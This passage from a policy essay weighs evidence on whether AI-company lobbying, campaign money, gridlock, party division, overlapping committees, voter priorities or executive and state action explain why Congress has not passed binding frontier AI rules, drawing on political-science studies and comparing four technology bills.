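According to the synopsis of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explain less than 5 per cent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful campaigns. In the table, however, the chance of any change is much lower when defenders are stronger, at 6 per cent rather than 24 per cent. These estimates are not experimental. Groups decide how much to spend partly based on their chances and what their opponents are doing, which can hide or exaggerate the effect of money.

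The study found that the White House mattered more than money. On seven of the twelve issues where an administration worked against existing policy, significant change followed within two years. From 2025 the White House mostly opposed new duties for AI developers, so the study would predict little change regardless of how much the companies spent. It would also predict a good chance of preemption, which the White House was pushing for, but preemption has not happened so far.

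Opponents of a bill also have an advantage because they need to stop it at only one stage. Suppose a bill must clear five stages and has a 60 per cent chance at each, which gives it about an 8 per cent chance overall. If supporters make one stage certain, the overall chance rises only to 13 per cent, but if opponents make one stage impossible, it falls to zero. Opponents also find it easier to stay united, since they can all agree on doing nothing. On 22 of the 98 issues, people who wanted change were split between rival proposals. In late 2026, supporters of frontier AI rules were also divided between several bills and over whether states should be able to go further.

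The advantage of existing policy should carry over well to AI, because it comes largely from how Congress works, which has changed little since 2002. The findings on money are less certain to apply, since the study predates super PACs and the gap in knowledge between AI developers and their regulators is wider than in most industries. AI companies also started from an unusually comfortable position, because they began with no specific rules without having to fight for that, while existing policy in older industries already includes the results of earlier lobbying by all sides.

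### Contributions and votes

*Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed nearly 40 studies of PAC contributions and roll-call votes in Congress. In about three-quarters of the tests, contributions had no statistically significant effect or appeared to reduce support for the donor's position.

It is hard to tell whether donations change votes, because donors give to politicians who already agree with them. Ansolabehere and colleagues tried to get around this using the scores, from 0 to 100, that the US Chamber of Commerce gave House members between 1978 and 1994 for voting its way. In a simple comparison, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a score at most 2 points higher, while being a Republican rather than a Democrat was associated with a score more than 30 points higher. When they tracked the same members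 over time as the contributions they received rose and fell, the effect of money disappeared.

Ansolabehere and colleagues also asked why companies give so little if money buys policy, a puzzle that the economist Gordon Tullock had posed in 1972. Defence contractors and their employees gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties in 2000, a year when the government bought about $134 billion of goods and services from the industry. By one estimate, $192,000 from sugar producers in 1985 saved a subsidy worth more than $5 billion over five years. If such returns were common, companies would rush to give. But 40 per cent of the 500 largest American companies had no PAC, and few PAC contributions came near the legal limit. Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that most political giving is closer to charity than to investment, and that people give because they care about politics.

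That was before court rulings in 2010 allowed unlimited donations to super PACs. Babenko, Fedaseyeu and Xu (2025), in *Mega-Donors and Representation of the Wealthy in the Wake of Citizens United*, found that the top 1 per cent of donors supplied 7.4 per cent of political money before the rulings and 22.7 per cent in 2018. They also compared votes in Congress with the views on the same bills that people of different incomes gave in a large survey. After 2010, members voted with the three highest income groups 2.1 percentage points more often and with the three lowest 4.2 points less often.

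The shift was larger among members who relied more on the biggest donors. Those donors might have picked members who were already moving their way, so Babenko and colleagues looked at donors' deaths, which cut off money for reasons unrelated to how a member votes. They found the same pattern. This is stronger evidence that money matters than most of the older studies provide.

It also applies better to Leading the Future, which got most of its money from four people. But the effect was strongest on taxes and spending, where wealthy people tend to agree, whereas wealthy people in the AI industry are funding both sides of the argument over regulation. Voting records also can't explain what has happened to frontier safety bills, because those bills have stalled before reaching a floor vote.

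### Access and effort

Money might instead affect whom politicians listen to. Kalla and Broockman's *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* describes an experiment from the summer of 2013. The liberal group CREDO Action asked 191 House offices, all of one party, to meet some of its members about a bill to ban a chemical. All the prospective visitors had donated to political campaigns, and the group told a randomly chosen third of the offices this. It told the others only that the visitors were constituents.

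A member of Congress or chief of staff agreed to a meeting in 12.5 per cent of the offices that knew about the donations and in 2.4 per cent of the rest. Because CREDO chose at random which offices to tell, shared politics can't explain the gap. The offices that knew were no more likely to grant a meeting of some kind, but the donors met more senior people there.

The percentages represent only eight of 64 offices and three of 127, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The experiment also did not show that access changes policy, since only nine members later cosponsored the bill, in equal proportions in the two groups. Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, found no sign of favouritism towards donors in an experiment with city governments in five states. However, they tested responses to public-records requests, which officials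 must legally answer regardless of who sends them.

Donations probably give the head of OpenAI or Nvidia little access to politicians that they would not have anyway. They may help a start-up, a new trade group or a safety organisation more.

Lobbyists may use their access mainly to help allied legislators, as Hall and Deardorff's subsidy model predicts. This help works much like a matching grant, so it should change how hard legislators work on a cause more than how they vote. The theory doesn't estimate the size of this effect, but it could explain why so many studies of votes find no influence.

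Money could also make an ally work less. One lobbyist told Baumgartner and colleagues about a politician who voted the right way but would not press colleagues to join him. The lobbyist said the politician's hopes of raising money from business, particularly high-tech companies, had made him "unwilling to lead this fight". A study of votes would have counted him as a loyal supporter. For AI, the useful evidence would be whether a bill's sponsor asked for a markup, looked for cosponsors or called in political favours.

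### Whose preferences become policy

Gilens and Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) is the best-known study of unequal influence. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people favoured a change in federal policy, then checked whether the change happened within four years. They compared the views of middle-income people, the views of people at the 90th percentile of income, and the positions of powerful interest groups.

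With the views of affluent people and interest groups held constant, the views of middle-income people made almost no difference. A proposed policy change had about a 30 per cent chance of adoption whether few or many of them wanted it. The chance rose from 18 to 45 per cent as support among the affluent went from one in five to four in five. It was 16 per cent when interest groups strongly opposed the change and 47 per cent when they strongly favoured it. The three factors together explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in outcomes.

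Critics have mostly attacked the finding about income. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien re-examined the same data in *When do the Rich Win?* and found that majorities of rich and middle-income people agreed in nine cases out of ten. In the 185 cases where they disagreed, the rich won 53 per cent of the time, according to Reason's *No, the U.S. Is Not an Oligarchy*.

In 2026 the political scientist Peter Enns made a different objection, which he discussed with the statistician Andrew Gelman in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires …”?* (2026). Gilens's original research had concentrated on questions where income groups disagreed, and Enns argues that this choice produced the result. A reader of the exchange offered a simple illustration. Imagine four policies:

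| Policy | Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Chance of passing if both count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| C | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| D | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Looking only at B and C, where the groups disagree, makes support among the poor appear to have no effect, even though politicians are giving it equal weight. Gelman accepted the statistical point but doubted that it changes the political conclusion much, because proposals are still more likely to pass when the affluent want them more than others do. Enns disputes that this is an advantage. Both agree that the data reveal little about the very rich, since the study's "affluent" people had household incomes of about $146,000.

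These objections mostly don't affect the result for interest groups, which is the one that matters for AI. It predicts that a frontier bill will struggle if powerful groups oppose it. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) suggests that this is compatible with the finding that the richer side wins only half the time, because the positions of a few established groups matter while the total money on each side cancels out. If so, knowing whether the Chamber of Commerce opposes an AI bill is more useful than adding up everyone's spending. However, Gilens and Page could not rule out that groups tend to back changes that were going to happen anyway, and AI companies have often disagreed with each other.

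### How an undetectable effect can pay

*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, a 2016 paper by the economist Karam Kang, covers federal energy legislation in 2007 and 2008. Kang built a model in which companies choose how much to spend for or against each policy, and fitted it to their actual lobbying. Spending changed a policy's chance of enactment only very slightly, but the policies were worth so much to companies that the average return on lobbying was more than 130 per cent.

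As an invented example, suppose a safety rule would cost the AI industry $10 billion, and $5 million of lobbying lowers the rule's chance of passing from 10 per cent to 9.9 per cent. The expected gain is 0.1 per cent of $10 billion, or $10 million, which is twice what the industry spent. The lobbying would break even if it lowered the chance by only 0.05 percentage points.

No study could detect such an effect. Telling a 10 per cent chance from a 9.9 per cent one by the usual statistical standards would require about 1.4 million bills that faced this lobbying and as many that did not, and Baumgartner and colleagues studied only 98 issues.

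The example may also help explain Tullock's puzzle. If ten equal companies share the $10 billion cost, each gains only $1 million from the lobbying, so none would pay the $5 million alone, and each would rather let the others pay. This is less of a problem in frontier AI because there are few developers, and trade associations can split the cost of lobbying among their members.

None of this proves that AI lobbying works. A company's records would look the same whether it spent its $5 million well or wasted it. Kang's result also depends on a model of how companies decide what to spend, and energy companies can estimate the value of a subsidy far better than an AI developer can estimate the cost of a licensing system that has never existed.

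### Bills that nobody introduces

Influence is hardest to study when it works early, because a bill that nobody introduces leaves no record. Baumgartner and colleagues studied many issues that had not yet reached Congress's formal agenda, but only if a lobbyist was already working on them. Gilens and Page could include only proposals that pollsters had asked about.

Counting money can also miss influence, because a credible threat to spend may work without any spending. Kalla and Broockman compare this to judging how much guns help robbers by counting only the robberies in which someone fires a shot. But lawmakers abandon ideas for many other reasons, including lack of time and second thoughts, so the absence of a bill isn't evidence of influence.

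Studies that follow one bill at a time also miss the benefits of lobbying on many. Researchers writing for the political science site Good Authority argue that business can lose individual policy fights and still come out ahead overall, because it can afford to pursue many issues at once while citizen groups must choose among them. Meta can send lobbyists to every committee that takes up AI, whereas a small safety group may have to pick one bill.

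Lobbying can also weaken a bill without stopping it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes this happening to a California bill on the data that developers use to train AI. Committee amendments replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary". As lobbyists raised further objections, legislators added exemptions, let developers give general ranges instead of exact figures, and limited the bill to generative AI. Because the bill passed, a study that counted only passes and failures would treat the outcome as a defeat for the bill's opponents. The sequence of changes suggests that the opponents influenced the text, though legislators may have found some of the objections reasonable.

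Research on AI policy has so far described companies' activities more than it has measured their effects. Tran and colleagues, for example, described companies' comments to agencies. Federal lobbying reports are too vague to measure those effects. Even with more detailed reports, a statistical study could not separate the effect of lobbying from everything else that stops a bill, because Congress has considered only a handful of bills that would bind frontier developers.

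## What else could explain why Congress has not acted?

Congress passes very few of the bills its members introduce, whether or not a company opposes them. Other possible reasons for the lack of frontier AI rules include party division, committees with overlapping jurisdictions, doubt about what to do, voters' other concerns, and the readiness of presidents and states to act instead. Most of these would have produced the same result without any lobbying by AI companies.

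### Few bills of any kind become law

By 2 December 2026, 149 of the roughly 17,500 bills in the 119th Congress had become law, or 0.9 per cent, according to USAFacts' *How many laws has Congress passed in its current term?* (2026). Another 87 per cent had gone to a committee and never left it.

The table compares recent Congresses. The figures for legislation introduced before 2025 and the number of laws for the 118th Congress come from LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature*. The numbers of laws for earlier Congresses come from Brookings' *Congressional Workload, 80th-117th Congresses, 1947-2022* (2024).

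| Congress | Measures introduced | Laws enacted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115th (2017–18) | 13,557 | 442 | 3.3% |
| 116th (2019–20) | 16,601 | 344 | 2.1% |
| 117th (2021–22) | 17,823 | 362 | 2.0% |
| 118th (2023–24) | 19,315 | 275 | 1.4% |
| 119th (to 2 December 2026) | about 17,500 | 149 | 0.9% |

These shares are slightly too low for the earlier Congresses, because LegiScan's totals include resolutions that could never become law. LegiScan counts only 338 laws for the 115th Congress, which would make that Congress's share 2.5 per cent.

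Senators first proposed licensing frontier models in 2023, so the whole debate over binding rules has taken place during two unusually unproductive Congresses, the 118th and 119th. Congress passed an average of about 828 laws per two-year term in the 1950s and 355 across five recent terms (Roll Call's *Lawmaking lows?* (2024)). The 118th then passed the fewest since at least the 1980s (Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024)). In October 2026, *So Far, the 119th Congress Is Among the Least Productive* (DeSilver, 2026) ranked the 119th as the second least productive of the past four decades.

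The end of 2026 was no better. On 18 November, House leaders cancelled a procedural vote on two Republican bills because 14 Republicans were absent (Rosenberg, 2026, *Republican Hopes Fade for Passing Major Lame-Duck Priorities*). The next day, the House left for a Thanksgiving break until the end of the month.

AI bills seem to do about as well as other bills. If the 392 AI bills that Stanford HAI counted in the 118th Congress had passed at the average rate of 1.4 per cent, five or six would have become law, and Stanford HAI counted four that did in 2024 alone. Duplicate bills and bills absorbed into larger laws distort both rates, so comparing them is safer than relying on either one. At the average rate, none of the few bills that would bind frontier developers would be expected to pass. If ten such bills each had an independent 1.4 per cent chance, there would be an 87 per cent chance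 that all ten failed.

But counting laws understates how much Congress does, because laws have become much longer. The average law grew from 2.5 pages in 1947–48 to 24 pages in 2021–22. The University of Virginia's *Is Congress Getting Anything Done?* reports that the 118th Congress enacted about 200 bills inside larger packages and more than 200 on their own. For 2025, The Fulcrum counts 196 enacted bills, rather than 61, by including those folded into larger laws.

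Many AI measures pass as parts of larger laws. *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* (Narayanan and Subbu Rathinam, 2025) analysed 147 AI-related laws enacted between January 2020 and March 2025, most of them taken from defence acts. That number evidently counts the parts of a large law separately. Since Congress passed so many AI provisions, the low rate of lawmaking can't fully explain why none of them put a safety duty on frontier developers.

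### A measure of gridlock

A count of bills also gives a bill naming a post office the same weight as a bill licensing AI. The political scientist Sarah Binder developed a measure that covers only prominent issues. She read unsigned editorials in the *New York Times*, listed the issues that came up at least four times in a Congress, and checked whether Congress had passed a law on each. Her gridlock score is the share of issues on which it had not. By the end of her series in 2012, the score was 75 per cent, according to Brookings' *Polarized We Govern?*. On that evidence, Congress usually does not pass a law on a prominent issue.

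Loffredo and Yun (2025), in *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions*, produced a newer version of the score by having an AI agent search all the newspaper's articles instead of its editorials. The agent found ten issues for the 116th Congress, six of which had led to at least one law, so the gridlock score was 40 per cent. Because the methods differ, this lower score doesn't show that gridlock has fallen since 2012.

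Their test is generous, because any related law was enough to keep an issue from counting as deadlocked. "Tech Regulation and Privacy" was one of the six issues with a law, although Congress passed no general privacy law in those years. By the same test, the TAKE IT DOWN Act could take AI off the list of deadlocked issues for the 119th Congress, even though frontier developers still had no federal safety duties.

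### Party division

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) found that AI rules initially had support in both parties, partly because neither party was yet identified with the issue and legislators listened to academics whom both sides trusted. Cooperation became harder as AI became tied to issues that already divided the parties, lobbying became more coordinated, and the proposed rules became stricter. The paper draws on a survey of 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and a study of how Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed early AI laws. Only about 2 per cent of the legislators contacted answered the survey, though the sample resembled legislators as a whole fairly well.

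The main study of party differences in Congress is *When AI Meets AI*, by Heonuk Ha of the University of Michigan, who described it in Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025). Ha took 204 AI bills from 2021 to 2024, of which 113 came from the House and 91 from the Senate. Democrats sponsored about 70 per cent of them. Ha then used software to sort the bills into five themes according to the words in their summaries:

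- technology and innovation;
- government operations and the regulation of content;
- research and education;
- data and digital governance;
- health care and human services.

Democrats put more emphasis on education and public welfare, and Republicans on national security, defence and reducing risk. Ha also counted positive and negative words and found that Democrats wrote about AI more favourably in their bills. Both parties saw a need for some regulation, especially of data privacy and misuse.

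None of the five themes is the safety of frontier models, which suggests that few of the bills dealt mainly with it. The method is also rough, because Ha worked from summaries of 50 to 100 words, chose the number of themes and named them himself. The study covers what members proposed, not how they voted, so it can't show that party division stopped any bill. Given the 70 per cent figure, though, party division might have stopped some, because Republicans ran the House in 2023 and 2024, and a majority party's committee chairs have little reason to advance the minority's bills.

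By mid-2026 the parties' attitudes looked quite different. A journalist at NOTUS sorted 256 members of Congress by their public statements and bills. Nearly 70 per cent of the Republicans seemed generally positive about AI, and nearly 60 per cent of the Democrats seemed generally critical. Fewer than 15 per cent of either party took the opposite view. This does not necessarily contradict Ha, since a Democrat who writes a hopeful bill about AI in hospitals can still want strict rules for developers. The president had also changed. Representative Seth Magaziner, a Democrat, told NOTUS that Trump's hands-off approach had "really set things back in Congress".

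The journalist called the method subjective, and about a dozen Democrats moved from "critical" to "mixed" after their offices complained. These complaints suggest the party wasn't united behind strict rules.

There is also evidence that the parties can agree on regulating AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that support for regulating AI among local elected officials rose from 56 per cent in 2022 to 74 per cent in 2023, and from 43 to 68 per cent among the Republicans. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act and the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill each have sponsors from both parties.

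A pair of sponsors from different parties is weak evidence of broad bipartisan support, however. *How coalition size shapes bill cosponsorship in the U.S. Congress* (Pereira, Preti and colleagues, 2026) examines who signed on to bills between 1973 and 2025. It finds that as Congress polarised, groups of a few dozen sponsors became much more partisan, while small groups stayed about as mixed as ever. A frontier AI bill has to build a coalition of a few dozen before it can win a majority.

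Members of Congress can also agree that AI needs rules but disagree about which ones. In the AI hearings of 2023, Republicans were far more likely to raise competition with China, and Democrats to raise discrimination, misinformation and labour, according to Chamber of Progress' *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers*. Just before the 2024 election, Axios (2024) expected trouble whoever won, because of divisions within the parties as well as between them. The dispute over preemption has since divided Republicans.

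### Too many committees

More than two dozen congressional committees have authority over some part of AI, according to the Federal Bar Association. At least eight held hearings on it in the first half of 2025, on subjects from trade secrets to schools. When several committees share a bill, each can delay it or ask for changes, and no chair gets all the credit for passing it. The committees are also busy. By June 2026, the House Energy and Commerce Committee, one of the most important for technology, had 1,477 bills before it.

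Overlapping committee jurisdiction explains inaction on broad AI bills better than on narrow ones. The Great American AI Act draft covered schools and jobs data as well as frontier models, which would have given many committees a claim to it. A bill confined to safety duties for a few developers needs fewer committees, and the House sent the FRONTIER Act to only two. Even so, that bill did not get a vote in its first months. Overlapping committees make a bill harder to pass, but a determined majority can usually overcome this because party leaders can speed up committees or use a must-pass bill to go around them.

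### Doubt about the risks and remedies

Lawmakers may hesitate because they don't know how dangerous frontier models are or which rules would help. In the survey by Hatz and colleagues, 52 per cent of local officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 30 per cent felt well enough informed. Members of Congress have more staff, but few of those staff have technical training. Chinnu Parinandi, who studies state AI laws at the University of Colorado, told the Niskanen Center that lawmakers also struggle to work out what the public wants. They have a better, though still incomplete, idea of what the companies want.

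Uncertainty about the right remedies could also explain the inaction. In late 2026, members who wanted binding rules still disagreed about who should test models and whether officials should be able to block a release. A lawmaker could reasonably support regulation but think every available bill was bad.

But uncertainty is a poor reason to reject the evidence-gathering rules that Casper and colleagues proposed, and Congress has not passed those either. Lawmakers have also acted on uncertain dangers before. They passed the TikTok law mainly because of what the Chinese government might do with the app, and had shown the public little proof that Beijing had already done so.

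### Voters who agree but have other priorities

Americans favour AI rules by large margins. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 58 per cent of adults worried more that the government would do too little to regulate AI, while 21 per cent worried more that it would go too far. In a Gallup survey that spring, 80 per cent wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development.

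People answering such questions don't have to weigh AI against prices or health care. Shortly before the 2024 election, Gallup asked voters how much each of 22 issues mattered to their choice of president. The economy came first, with 52 per cent calling it extremely important. AI was not on the list, which suggests that few people expected it to affect the vote.

A member of Congress who ignored frontier AI in 2024 therefore risked very little. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business gets its way most easily on issues that few voters follow. If so, low public interest in AI also helps companies' lobbying succeed.

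This changed in 2026, at least for data centres, which voters rejected in nearly all of that November's local ballot measures. The Guardrails Alliance poll on AI super PACs is weaker evidence of what voters care about. Respondents were told about the money before being asked for their reaction, so the poll doesn't show how many would have thought of it unprompted. Voters may also oppose a data centre because they worry about electricity bills, without having a view on testing models for catastrophic risks.

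Politicians noticed the change anyway. After the election, NPR described AI regulation as a big priority for the incoming Congress (McQue 2026, *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*). Low priority therefore explains Congress's inaction in 2023 and 2024 better than its inaction at the end of 2026.

### Presidents and states acting instead

Congress may feel less need to legislate when the president acts first. Trump issued 221 executive orders in 2025, compared with Biden's 162 in four years, according to the ABA Journal's *Report from Governmental Affairs*. Trump's total was more than three for every bill he signed. On AI, Biden ordered developers to report their safety tests, and Trump later set up voluntary reviews and used export controls against a single model. Each step dealt with part of the problem without a vote in Congress.

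State legislatures also pass AI bills at a much higher rate than Congress does. PYMNTS's *States Have Introduced 260 AI-Related Bills So Far This Year* (2025) reports that the Brookings Institution counted 260 state measures in the first half of 2025, of which 22, or more than 8 per cent, had already become law.

It is hard to tell whether presidents and states cause Congress's inaction by acting first, because they often say they are acting because Congress hasn't. Trump's revocation of Biden's order in January 2025 offers a partial test. If the order's reporting duty had been relieving pressure on Congress, revoking it should have restored that pressure, but Congress didn't replace the duty. This is weak evidence, because the 2024 election had also put Republicans who disliked the order in charge of both chambers. State laws can also push Congress towards acting, as the companies' demand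 for federal preemption shows.

### Four other technology bills

Bills on other technology issues went through the same Congress with different combinations of industry support, public attention and party agreement.

| Bill | Industry's position | Public attention | Party agreement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Data Privacy and Protection Act (2022) | Divided. Many companies wanted one national standard; the US Chamber of Commerce opposed this version | Low | House committee approved it 53–2; leading Democrats objected | No vote in either chamber |
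| Kids Online Safety Act (2024) | Divided. Microsoft, Snap and X supported it; NetChoice, a trade group that includes Meta and Google, opposed it | High | Senate passed it 91–3; House Republican leaders objected | No House vote |
| TikTok divestment law (2024) | ByteDance, TikTok's owner, fought it with record lobbying of about $10 million that year | Very high | House passed it 352–65; Senate passed it 79–18 in a foreign aid package | Became law |
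| TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025) | Meta, Google, Microsoft and others supported it | High | House passed it 409–2; Senate passed it without a recorded objection | Became law |

The privacy bill would have limited the data that companies collect, let people sue over some violations and overridden most state privacy laws. Nancy Pelosi, then the House Speaker, said it protected Californians less than their own law did. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought its enforcement was too weak. The Chamber of Commerce objected to the right to sue. Any of these objections might have been enough to stop the bill.

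The Kids Online Safety Act would have required platforms to take reasonable care to protect minors from harms such as eating disorders. Parents whose children had died campaigned for it in Washington. It had public attention and the support of nearly the whole Senate, so neither voters' indifference nor party division among senators explains its failure. House Speaker Mike Johnson, Majority Leader Steve Scalise and civil liberties groups said they were worried about free speech. Large technology companies wanted the bill to fail, but the public record doesn't show whether they influenced Johnson and Scalise. The Indiana Lawyer's *Congress limps toward the end of a disappointing session* lists children's online safety, railway safety and the farm bill among several bipartisan efforts that had failed by the summer of 2024.

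Congress passed the TikTok bill seven weeks after its introduction. A House committee approved it 50–0 within two days, and leaders later attached it to military aid for Ukraine and Israel. ByteDance's lobbying and a flood of calls from TikTok users didn't stop it, which shows that a company can spend heavily and still lose. But ByteDance was Chinese-owned in a year when both parties wanted to look tough on China, and American rivals such as Meta stood to gain from a ban. OpenAI and Google have neither disadvantage. The law also had less effect at first than its supporters expected, because Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement in 2025.

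The TAKE IT DOWN Act shows that Congress will impose binding duties on technology companies when the companies accept those duties. Its sponsors also had Melania Trump's support and victims willing to testify, and removing an image on request costs a large platform little. Companies may have supported the bill because they expected it to pass, so their support isn't necessarily why it passed.

The positions of American technology companies fit all four outcomes fairly well. Congress passed the bill they supported and the one aimed at a foreign rival, but not the two that divided them. The positions of congressional leaders fit just as well. Someone with power over the agenda objected to each bill that failed, and leaders in both chambers let the other two through. Agreement among ordinary members was not enough. The Fulcrum found the same in a review of 56 House votes. Although 33 of the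 votes were very bipartisan, only three of the 56 bills had become law by the time of the review.

### What the outcomes can't distinguish

The next table shows what each explanation predicts for a binding bill that AI companies oppose and for a bill they want.

| Main cause | Bill that companies oppose | Bill that companies want |
|---|---|---|
| Companies generally get their way | Fails | Passes |
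| Companies can block bills but not pass them | Fails | Usually fails |
| Few bills of any kind become law | Usually fails | Usually fails |
| Party division | Fails if the parties disagree | Fails if the parties disagree |
| Overlapping committees | Usually fails on its own | Usually fails on its own |
| Doubt about risks and remedies | Usually fails | May pass if it only funds research or voluntary tests |
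| Low priority among voters | Usually fails | May pass unnoticed |
| Presidents and states act instead | Usually fails | Usually fails |

A bill binding frontier developers would probably fail under every one of these explanations, so the failure of such bills, however many, can't show which explanation is right.

Bills that companies want are better evidence about their influence than bills they oppose. Companies wanted the AI Safety Institute bill and preemption, and both failed. These failures count against the idea that companies generally get their way, but not against the idea that they can block bills they dislike. Because Congress passes few laws and existing policy has a built-in advantage, a bill that companies blocked would be hard to distinguish from one that would have failed anyway.

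Several of these causes overlap with company influence. Jacobson and colleagues name coordinated lobbying as one reason that cooperation between the parties narrowed. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told NOTUS that AI companies' election spending "obviously affects members of Congress", and the article lists fundraising among the reasons for Democrats' caution. Companies also hold much of the information that would reduce lawmakers' doubts. If a committee chair drops a bill because the parties disagree or the evidence is thin, companies may have contributed to the disagreement or withheld the evidence.

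The next Congress can help test some of these explanations. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, after an election in which AI mattered more than before. If Republican control and low public interest were the main obstacles, committees should approve binding frontier AI bills and leaders should schedule votes on them, even if a filibuster or Trump's veto then stops them. If the bills still stall in committees whose chairs say they support them, party control and voters' indifference will explain much less. Crowded committees, disagreement over remedies and pressure from companies would all remain possible explanations, and distinguishing between them would require evidence of who spoke to the chairs and what they said.
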